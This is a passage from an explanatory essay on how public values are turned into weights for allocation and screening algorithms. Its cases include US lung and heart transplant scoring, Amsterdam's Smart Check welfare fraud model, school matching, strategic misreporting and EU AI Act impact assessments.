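| 2:1 | 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |
| 2:1 | 15% | 236 | 24.1% | 288 |
| 2:1 | 20% | 247 | 23.9% | 245 |

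The adopted option did not have the fewest deaths. Putting twice as much weight on urgency would have prevented another 29 deaths on the waiting list. The death rate within two years of a transplant would have been about 0.3 percentage points higher, but that increase would take more than 10,000 transplants to cause 29 additional deaths, and fewer than 3,500 people a year receive lung transplants in the United States. The case for equal weights therefore has to rest on survival beyond two years and on the exercise, in which every group gave survival after a transplant more weight than the existing score did.

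The resulting composite allocation score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ W_k × R_k

Here W_k is the weight of attribute k and R_k is the candidate's rating on it, from 0 to 100. A candidate with an urgency rating of 75.608 gets 25% of that, or 18.902 points. A candidate under 18 gets the full 20 points for age. An adult with otherwise identical ratings therefore needs an urgency rating at least 80 higher to match a child's score.

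The ratings contain value judgements too. The committee made the urgency scale a curve, so that losing one day matters far more to someone with four days left than to someone with a hundred. It made the scale for survival after a transplant a straight line, reasoning that every extra day of life is worth the same. Nobody had been asked about the shape of these scales in the exercise.

Computers predicted survival, ran simulations and analyzed trade-offs, but no algorithm searched for the rule that would do best on a stated objective. The committee compared the options and decided. A review board can also raise a candidate's score if doctors argue that the formula set it too low.

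### After 9 March 2023

The new score took effect on 9 March 2023, and within three months candidates with blood type O were getting fewer transplants. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, while other candidates can accept type O lungs as well as their own type. The old groups had protected type O candidates by putting candidates with the donor's blood type first, and the new score gave them too few points to make up for losing that protection. On 27 September 2023 the OPTN changed the rating scale for blood type.

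The most detailed public account is Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*. They compare the year before the change with the year after it:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 281 | 327 |
| Deaths, or removals as too sick, per 100 patient-years | 24 | 17 |
| Candidates with a request for an exception | 169 | 307 |

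After the correction, the transplant rate for type O returned to roughly its old level. The transplant rate rose for all height groups except the tallest adults. It barely changed for children under 12 and rose slightly for teenagers, although both groups are small.

Later reports had similar findings. The *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, found that deaths on the waiting list were still lower than before the policy and that the share of recipients alive after six months was unchanged. It found no noticeable pattern by region or hospital size. Fewer than ten prior living donors had joined the list, and all had received a transplant. A two-year report followed in May 2025. Minutes of the committee's discussion of it record a suggestion to redraw the categories for candidates with antibodies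 against many donors once there are more such candidates to study (OPTN, 2025).

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the new score. OPTN (2023) figures show 1,543 lung transplants in the first six months, up from 1,387 in the six months before. But Weiss and Hawkins found that surgeons used about 17% of donors' lungs both before and after the change. If that share stayed the same while transplants rose, much of the increase must have come from additional donors, and a scoring rule doesn't add donors. More donors would also have reduced deaths under the old rule. HealthDay's *Use of composite allocation score for lung transplant wait list improves outcomes* (2025) reports a separate cohort study that also found better outcomes, but that study too compared earlier patients with later ones. OPTN/SRTR figures for 2024 show a record 3,375 adult transplants and only a modest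 fall in adult deaths before transplant.

The gap between women's and men's lung transplant rates narrowed under the new score but did not close. Women received transplants at 0.68 times the rate of comparable men in the year before the change and 0.84 times in the year after, according to a study covered in HealthDay's *Women continue to be less likely to receive lung transplants than men*. The score's points for height may have helped, since women are shorter on average and short candidates need small lungs, but the comparison does not isolate that effect.

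The original weights may no longer apply. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, quotes a November 2025 committee summary that records a unanimous vote to leave the points unchanged. It also links to a later notice that changes to the score are in effect, and to a May 2026 OPTN bulletin that cites an emergency procedure. The foundation is campaigning against the new policy, arguing that the OPTN skipped clinical modelling and should complete it.

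### A learned policy for hearts

Heart allocation still uses the older kind of rule, which sorts candidates into 68 tiers by medical status, blood type and distance, then orders them within each tier by waiting time. The OPTN is considering a composite score for hearts too. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people instead about the results they want from the whole system.

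One of their questions offered two options. Option A gained 9.7 life-years per donor heart and had 2,324 deaths a year on the waiting list. Option B gained 10.4 life-years per heart and had 1,632 deaths, but 95 fewer people a year would get a transplant within a year of joining the list, and 55 fewer people from disadvantaged communities would get one at all. Participants also saw the rate for patients whose blood type or antibodies make them hard to match, and the average distance a heart travels. They could choose A, B or "too close to call".

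The questions were adaptive, and on average the program needed 39.8 of them, with a minimum of 17 and a maximum of 74. Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy in three steps:

1. A computer took the donors and patients of January to March 2019 and, knowing everything that would happen in those months, calculated the allocation with the highest total under the average weights.
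2. A neural network learned to imitate those choices using only what was known when each heart became available.
3. The researchers ran the network on records from April to December 2019, which it had not trained on.

For comparison, they also simulated the current policy and a greedy rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years.

| Outcome | Mean weight (standard deviation) | Current | Greedy | Learned | Best in hindsight |
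|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per heart | 0.37 (0.17) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 (0.20) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 (0.09) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 (0.08) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 (0.16) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
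| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Total score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible score | | 66% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The learned policy beat the current one on everything except distance. Zilberstein and colleagues conclude that it is much better aligned with human values.

### Whose values, and how much they changed

The participants were 26 members of academic communities. More than half had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the US Northeast. The published participant table doesn't show whether any of them had ever waited for a heart or treated someone who had. Another 22 people dropped out, after 8.3 questions on average, and their answers weren't counted. The sample's size doesn't make it representative of the country's large transplant centres or their patients, although the researchers point out that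 there are about 26 such centres.

The participants also disagreed with one another. The weight for hard-to-match patients has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, which suggests that a few people cared about this group far more than the rest did. If 24 people gave it a weight of 0.06 and two gave it 0.6, the figures would look much like this, and the mean would match nobody's weight. Even the order of the two heaviest weights is uncertain, because with 26 people the difference of 0.09 between them is less than twice its standard error. Zilberstein and colleagues chose the mean because it maximises the sum of the participants' utilities, and they acknowledge that it is one of many possible rules.

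The researchers tested the individual weights by asking everyone ten more questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding "too close to call" replies. Accuracy rises to 93.6% if we also disregard errors where the predicted scores differ by 0.1 or less. That allowance is generous, since the current policy and the learned one are only 0.133 apart.

A weighted sum also rules out some values in advance, such as a minimum that no group may fall below. The researchers checked whether this mattered by giving language models the earlier answers of the 13 participants who had written explanations, along with those explanations. The best language model predicted 79.2% of the 130 test answers and the weighted sum predicted 82.3%, a difference of four answers. The language models did not improve on the weighted sum, but this does not show that people think in weighted sums.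 In the Dutch lockdown experiment, many people objected to accepting deaths in exchange for lower taxes more strongly than separate weights on deaths and taxes could explain.

The greedy rule uses none of the elicited weights, yet it reaches 92% of the best possible score, compared with 95% for the learned policy and 66% for the current one. About nine-tenths of the learned policy's lead over the current one comes from life-years gained, which the greedy rule also delivers. Anyone who cared a good deal about life-years could have achieved most of that lead without a survey. The participants' other values added the step from 92% to 95%, which is important for some patients. The transplant rate for disadvantaged communities rises from 60.8% to 66.2%, while life-years gained fall by 0.11 per heart.

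The percentages depend on where the scale starts. The published scores match a scale that starts at 50% survival on the waiting list. If it started at 0% survival and every trade-off stayed the same, all four totals would rise by 0.28. The current policy would then reach 79% of the best possible score instead of 66%, and the learned policy would reach 97%. The ranking is sound, but the 66% figure doesn't measure how bad the present system is for patients.

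The scale also included results far from anything the policies produced. Participants chose between survival rates from 50% to 100%, but the four simulated policies were all within 0.3 percentage points of one another, so survival, which had the second-heaviest weight, had almost no effect on which policy ranked first. The scale for life-years ran from 5 to 22, so the current policy's 4.53 is worse than any option participants could have seen.

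The life-years are also predictions from statistical models, because nobody knows how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. The policy favours patients with high predictions, and the simulation scores it using those same predictions, so errors in the models inflate the result. The models were also fitted to registry data up to 2022, including the year of the test. As the study describes it, the simulation checks blood type and distance but doesn't account for hospitals turning down hearts, although in practice they accept fewer than 1% of offers.

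### Which patient first, or what result

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that the lung exercise confused means (the points a candidate gets for age or distance) with ends (results such as fewer deaths and more years of life). In the flood city, this is the difference between asking residents which street should get the first pump and asking how many days without water they would accept to save a given sum.

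The lung case supports much of this argument. No participant could have worked out in eight minutes, without a simulator, that 2:1 weights would lead to 231 deaths on the waiting list and 1:1 weights to 260. The community put children first, at 22%, yet the transplant rate for younger children hardly changed in the first year. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) adds that people using AHP compare two attributes with all else equal, although the attributes are correlated in real patients. For example, a very urgent patient may also be less likely to survive long after the operation.

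The dispute is harder to settle when people care about the means for their own sake. Anagnostides and colleagues discuss a tentative survey on hearts that gave prior living donors a weight of 13.9%. They argue that for a fixed group of patients the weight should apparently be zero, and that the best reason for a positive weight is to encourage future donations. Someone could reply that a person who donated a kidney is owed a place near the front even if this encourages no one else to donate. That is a view about how to treat a particular person, and it can't be captured by counting deaths or life-years. The same applies to the view of a lung committee member who would give an organ to a 14-year-old before a 50-year-old who would live longer with it, because the older patient has already had 50 years.

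Questions about ends can cover some of these views by adding another outcome, as the heart study did with its two disadvantaged groups. But a policy could raise a group's transplant rate while treating two nearly identical members very differently. US regulations also govern the means directly, requiring the OPTN to rank candidates by medical urgency using objective criteria and restricting the use of a candidate's place of residence. A hospital can explain a composite score to a patient by listing the points, but explaining why a neural network passed the patient over would be harder.

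A sensible compromise is to ask people which results they want, show them which patients a policy with those results would put first, and let them object if the order seems wrong. The lung committee did part of this when it looked at exchange rates and simulated deaths, but most of the 196 participants never had the chance.

### Once priority depends on a measurement

The 2018 heart rule gave high priority, status 2, to patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that helps a failing heart. Patients with a durable implanted pump moved down to status 4. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of patients who had a balloon pump while they waited then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Goodhart's law describes this pattern, which can hurt people because the pump can cause bleeding and reduce blood flow to other organs. Doctors have since moved towards a newer type of temporary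 pump, but they have the same incentive to use it.

A composite score removes the sharp boundaries between tiers, so a small change in treatment no longer lifts a patient past a whole group. Doctors can still raise a patient's score by altering the measurements it uses. A learned policy has the same problem, and if it is trained on records from before a rule change, it may learn from measurements that doctors will produce differently afterwards. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying less on devices and waiting time, which hospitals can influence, and checking a random sample of cases.

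Organisations can also bypass the ranking, in which case the formula's weights have no effect on who receives the organ. In 2023, about 19% of allocations across all organs went out of sequence, often because an organisation offered an organ directly to a chosen hospital. The stated reason is to avoid wasting organs that would deteriorate during a long series of offers, yet the number of discarded organs also rose. After federal scrutiny began in 2025, the share of out-of-sequence allocations fell to 9% by early 2026.

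Incentives can also affect the elicitation. Small rural hospitals gain if organs travel farther, while large urban ones gain if organs stay closer. Patients gain if their own characteristics get more weight. In the lung exercise, the staff who arrange organ placement gave more weight to efficient placement than any other group did. Efficient placement would make their work easier, but they may also know more about how placements fail, and the answers alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

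Averaging people's weights rewards exaggeration. Suppose 25 people give an attribute a mean weight of 0.10, and a 26th thinks it should be 0.13. An honest answer raises the mean to about 0.101, but an answer of 0.88 raises it to 0.13. A median would be much harder to manipulate, though it would give less influence to a minority with strong and sincere views. The heart study's participants had little to gain by exaggerating, since no hospital will use their weights, but real transplant centres and patients would have a great deal to gain.

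Anagnostides and colleagues also describe how a clinician might answer the accusation of gaming. A status tier is a crude estimate of how ill somebody is, and an experienced doctor may notice signs of danger that the rule leaves out. If a balloon pump is the only way to move such a patient up the list, using one may correct the rule's mistake. On this view, a system that left doctors no room for judgement would be worse for unusual patients.

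The lung data give this argument some support. Requests for exceptions nearly doubled after March 2023, but the monthly number fell after the OPTN corrected the blood-type scale. Hospitals had therefore probably made some of the requests to compensate for a real flaw in the new score rather than to get around it. There is no similar test for the rise in balloon pumps. Reviewers could provide one by checking a random sample of patients' records and judging whether each patient had needed the pump, without knowing how it affected the patient's place on the list.

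## Who defines the harms, and where elicitation fails

The people who answered the lung and heart surveys weighed attributes and outcomes that others had listed. They could say how much distance should matter relative to urgency, but could not add a harm missing from the list or answer that patients should not be ranked by formula at all.

A city that consults Harbour's residents has the same choice about what to ask. It can ask how much it is worth spending to prevent a day without services. It can ask what a flood does to people and build its outcome measures from the answers. It can also ask whether residents want a computer to recommend which district to defend, and be prepared to accept a refusal. Techniques for computing weights from answers help only with the first question.

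### Methods for writing the list

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised the Danish parliament, developed the scenario workshop in the early 1990s. Residents, officials, business people and engineers read short accounts of how their town might look years from now. They criticise the accounts, describe a future they would prefer, and work out who would have to do what to reach it. A resident of Harbour who read about the week after a storm might point out that the pharmacy had reopened but the home-care nurses couldn't cross the bridge, which a survey with a fixed list of harms would probably have missed.

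Harm-anticipation exercises are more structured. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses short stories about software for diagnosing disease and for hiring. Each story contains one fault, such as training data that leave out part of the population, and one person it affects. Participants and a language model marked the harms that could follow, and the researchers arranged the answers in an "ethical matrix", a table with the people affected in the rows and the faults in the columns. The expected harms differed between diagnosis and hiring. But the researchers took the types of harm from an existing classification, so participants mainly linked known harms to causes.

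Laypeople can also propose and rank remedies. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked 40 Americans to read stories about harms from generative AI in the news media, such as misinformation and job losses, and to suggest who should do what. After editing, this gave 228 proposals, which 86 other people rated. They rated fact-checking, transparency and education among the highest, and bans and strict limits among the lowest. The proposal that technology companies should need users' consent before training personalisation algorithms on them was among the highest rated for its type of harm, but a count of mentions would have ranked it low because it came up only once.

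Raters liked almost all the ideas, with an average agreement of 5.65 out of 7, so the ranking only weakly separates good ideas from bad ones. The sample was also unrepresentative. Participants wrote the remedies, but the researchers had already selected the ten harms.

In a follow-up, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, turned such ratings into part of an objective:

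F = αM − βC + γD

Each combination of remedies gets a score, F, which weights the expected reduction in harm (M), the cost (C) and the public's rating (D), calculated as priority multiplied by agreement. A computer searches for combinations with a high F. Political manipulation alone has 31 remedies, which give about two billion combinations. The search selected a few cheap and popular remedies when the weights were equal, and many remedies when M had more weight.

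The researchers kept a good deal of control over the result. They rated the costs themselves and gave the highest cost to any remedy that even one of them considered unworkable. Legal action against news organisations that spread fake news received the highest cost for this reason, although the public had rated their agreement with it at 5.8 out of 7. A language model estimated M by judging how much less severe a story sounded once the remedies were added. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that this measures perceived harm rather than actual harm.

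Members of citizens' panels have more opportunity to change the question, because they meet repeatedly and can question experts. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* describe a panel that follows the development of image-recognition software for public spaces from beginning to end. According to the guidelines, panels take a lot of time and involve one small group in depth instead of a broad public.

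It matters who sits on such a panel. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study of AI in welfare decisions in which people not receiving welfare consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted the AI, even when they were rewarded for a realistic answer. About 35,000 of Amsterdam's more than 900,000 residents receive welfare, so a panel of 12 residents drawn by lot would have about a 60% chance of including no recipients.

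Engineers can turn some of the harms people name into variables or limits. If nurses could not reach their patients, engineers can make missed visits a variable and give it a price or its own column in the table of plans. They can also set a limit, such as no patient going more than two days without a visit. But if a resident objects to any computer recommending which nursing home to evacuate, no variable or limit can address the objection. It is a reason not to build the policy, and somebody with authority has to accept or reject it.

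### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. This account draws mainly on the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which analyzes the model and its results.

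Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. A score above 0.56 led to further investigation. "Risk" meant the chance that an application was "investigation-worthy", a label taken from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. So, like the child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Smart Check partly predicted how officials judge people.

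The harm of a needless investigation was not part of that score. The city dealt with it through a fairness test, which required the share of people wrongly flagged to be the same in every group. Lighthouse Reports compared this with other measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, share of all applicants (the city's test) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
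| Wrongly flagged, share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, so a city that cared most about the accuracy of flags would have concluded that the model was unfair to them. Among applicants who had done nothing to justify an investigation, being non-Dutch raised the chance of being investigated by 18 percentage points, although the gap on the city's test was only 4 points.

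The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating. With such different shares, an imperfect model cannot make the groups equal on all of these measures. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure on its own test to 13.7%, with the same labels, non-Dutch applicants who didn't merit investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for Dutch ones. The test also doesn't limit the overall rate of wrongful flags. A model that wrongly flagged a third of every group would pass, though the city separately aimed to investigate fewer people.

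City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In response to the council's criticism, staff used fewer variables and left out age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

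The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the council would never have supported the idea because its members feared another scandal. A few years earlier, the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents had faced false accusations.

A 2022 test that had no consequences for applicants showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch people.

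The developers then reweighted the training data. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the opposite for the other cases. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In mid-2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The Pulitzer Center's article reports that it flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed scrutiny. One likely cause is that more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the flags. The bias was harder to explain because it had changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch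 people more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

Chance could account for some of this. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would be 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6. De Koning wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had spent an estimated €535,000, including a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

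Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose biases it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The outcome also left the Participation Council's main objection unanswered. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because the model had failed the city's tests, but a model that passed them would still have scored every applicant to find a few fraudulent ones.

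### Choices that leave out what people want

San Francisco let families rank its 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm matched children to schools according to those rankings. In 2018 the school district voted to replace the system. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, report that a council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which they could not express by ranking existing schools. The district also wanted mixed classrooms, but the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

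Only families who still have time after researching schools can go to a board meeting to demand better ones, though a defender of rankings could say such demands belong there. Robertson and Salehi still see a role for preferences, and think that collecting them can build trust where people have fairly equal power. They suggest that families could also rate what matters to them in a school, help set the priority rules and take part in public discussion.

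The format of a question also affects who can answer it well. Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, in *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, drew on 27 interviews in two school districts and found that parents need time and information to turn vague needs into a ranked list of schools, so parents with fewer resources have more trouble expressing their needs. A parent without a car may leave out a good school because no bus goes there, and the algorithm will treat the omission as a lack of interest. Support and simpler questions can reduce the effort required. But simpler questions usually let people express less, so a city may have to combine a short survey of many people with longer conversations with a few.

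### Answers that change

Surveys usually ask each question once. In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. For controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They changed more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

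Inconsistent answers limit how well any model of a person's values can perform. If someone gives their less usual answer 15% of the time, even a perfect model of their usual answers will be wrong in 15% of cases. Some of the heart study's wrong predictions may therefore come from participants' inconsistency rather than from wrong weights.

Random changes in people's answers partly cancel out when a computer estimates a few weights from many answers. Researchers can also repeat some questions and treat unstable answers as weak evidence. Neither remedy works if people change their minds for a reason, such as a conversation with a dialysis patient. The later answer may then be the better one, and an average of the two would represent a view the person no longer holds.

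### Averages that override a minority

Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton showed in 2023 that averaging people's weights can give a minority less influence than its size would suggest. Suppose 70% of residents care only about money and 30% only about days without services, so the averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If pairs of plans differ at random on both items, with equal spread, the two groups disagree on half of the pairs. The minority's preferred plan scores better under the averaged weights in only 26% of these disagreements, because the difference in days must be more than 7/3 times the difference in money.

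The shortfall grows as the groups' views move further apart. When the minority's weights are nearly opposite to the majority's, at an angle of 150 degrees, the minority wins about 13% of disputes. Feffer and colleagues also studied what happens when both groups misreport their weights to get their way. Sometimes the groups never settle on a stable set of answers, and whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

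Averaging is not the worst option, because majority rule would give the minority nothing in these disputes even if everyone were honest. Another option is to pick a resident at random for each decision and use that person's weights, which gives the minority 30% of disputes on average. Like a lottery between plans, this suits repeated decisions better than a one-time decision such as building a sea wall. If the minority needs protection from a particular harm, a limit on that harm protects them more reliably than a larger share of an average.

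### Answers that people give for effect

A transplant centre can shift an average by exaggerating, and replacing the average with another formula doesn't entirely prevent such manipulation. Suppose three residents rank the flood plans B, E, A and two rank them E, B, A. Under the Borda count, the voting method from the food donation study, B wins with 8 points against 7 for E. If the two residents pretend B is their last choice, B drops to 6 points and E wins.

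Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this difficulty is general. If a voting rule doesn't use chance, accepts every possible ranking and can select any of at least three options, then either one voter always gets their way or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking.

The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common, or that voters would recognise them. It also doesn't apply if preferences have a suitable structure. Suppose each resident has an ideal price for a person-day and likes other prices less the further they are from it. If the city adopts the median of the stated prices, nobody can gain by lying. Someone whose ideal is below the median can change the median only by stating a price above it, which moves the result further from their ideal.

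School matching can also avoid the problem, because each family cares about its own child's place rather than the whole allocation. San Francisco appears to have used a method under which honest ranking is the best strategy. Yet Robertson and Salehi cite experiments in which advice from other people strongly influenced whether participants ranked honestly. Such a method works fully only if people understand and believe that honest ranking is their best strategy.

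### Consultation without power

Amsterdam's participation guidelines credit the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but do not mention that the council asked the city to stop the project. Consultation can make a project look more acceptable than the people consulted found it. Robertson and colleagues cite research showing that participation often starts by assuming there must be a technical solution, so people can adjust a system but not question whether it should exist.

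The City of Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. According to its decision, *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), it did so because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check or suggest any connection to it.

A veto for the people affected would solve the problem of power, but recipients are not the only people with a stake in a welfare system. Vetoing a new tool also leaves the old process in place, including its biases. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, did not dispute that the existing process discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the rising cost of living, the burden of paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients.

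Elected politicians could have weighed these claims, but Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. Requiring elected officials to answer publicly, before any pilot, whenever an affected group asks for a project to end would be a modest improvement. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. That algorithm would have used similar data to reduce a different harm, and politicians could have compared the two projects.

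### Documents that keep a definition open

People can challenge a definition of harm only if they know what it is. In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, documents that explain what a learning system optimises and that its developers update throughout its use. Such a report covers:

1. **Purpose.** What the system is supposed to achieve, how the developers measure success, and which failures they know about.
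2. **Institutions.** Who runs the system, whom it affects, and how those people can seek redress.
3. **Implementation.** The reward, the data and the algorithm.
4. **Evaluation.** The tests the developers ran, and how closely these resemble real use.
5. **Maintenance.** When the developers will review the system, what would trigger an earlier change, and a log of past changes.

For the flood city, the report would include the price per person-day, who chose it, and a note that nobody had counted missed nursing visits. After a storm, the office would add what happened and say whether it had changed the reward.

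Amsterdam's public entry for Smart Check shows why updates matter. *Researchworthiness*, in the Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use and was last changed in September 2025. Yet it still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications need investigation, and as fairer to most groups than the existing process, though the pilot supported neither claim. A Reward Report would have a place for the pilot's result, but developers write these reports voluntarily and can leave out embarrassing facts.

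Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organizations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using certain high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific harms those groups might suffer. They must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if a harm occurs, including how to complain. They must send the results to a public authority and update the assessment if circumstances change.

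The duty covers only uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, and it exempts critical infrastructure. A tool like Smart Check would probably need an assessment, because the list includes decisions about public benefits. The flood city's policy probably wouldn't need one, because the list doesn't mention planning sea walls, and safety software for the water supply is exempt.

No organisation has to comply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older systems that public authorities use may have until 2 August 2030, but that date comes from Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which was published before the final text. The European Commission was still preparing a template for the assessment when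 it proposed the Omnibus.

The Omnibus kept the assessment but lets organisations refer to the data protection assessments they already carry out. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. The assessment might then detail who can see an applicant's bank records but say little about how a wrongful investigation affects the applicant.

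Article 27 also doesn't oblige an organisation to consult the people affected. One of the Act's introductory recitals says only that organisations could involve those people's representatives where appropriate. An organisation can also complete an assessment and then proceed. Amsterdam completed a human rights assessment of Smart Check and consulted recipients, and it still ran the pilot.
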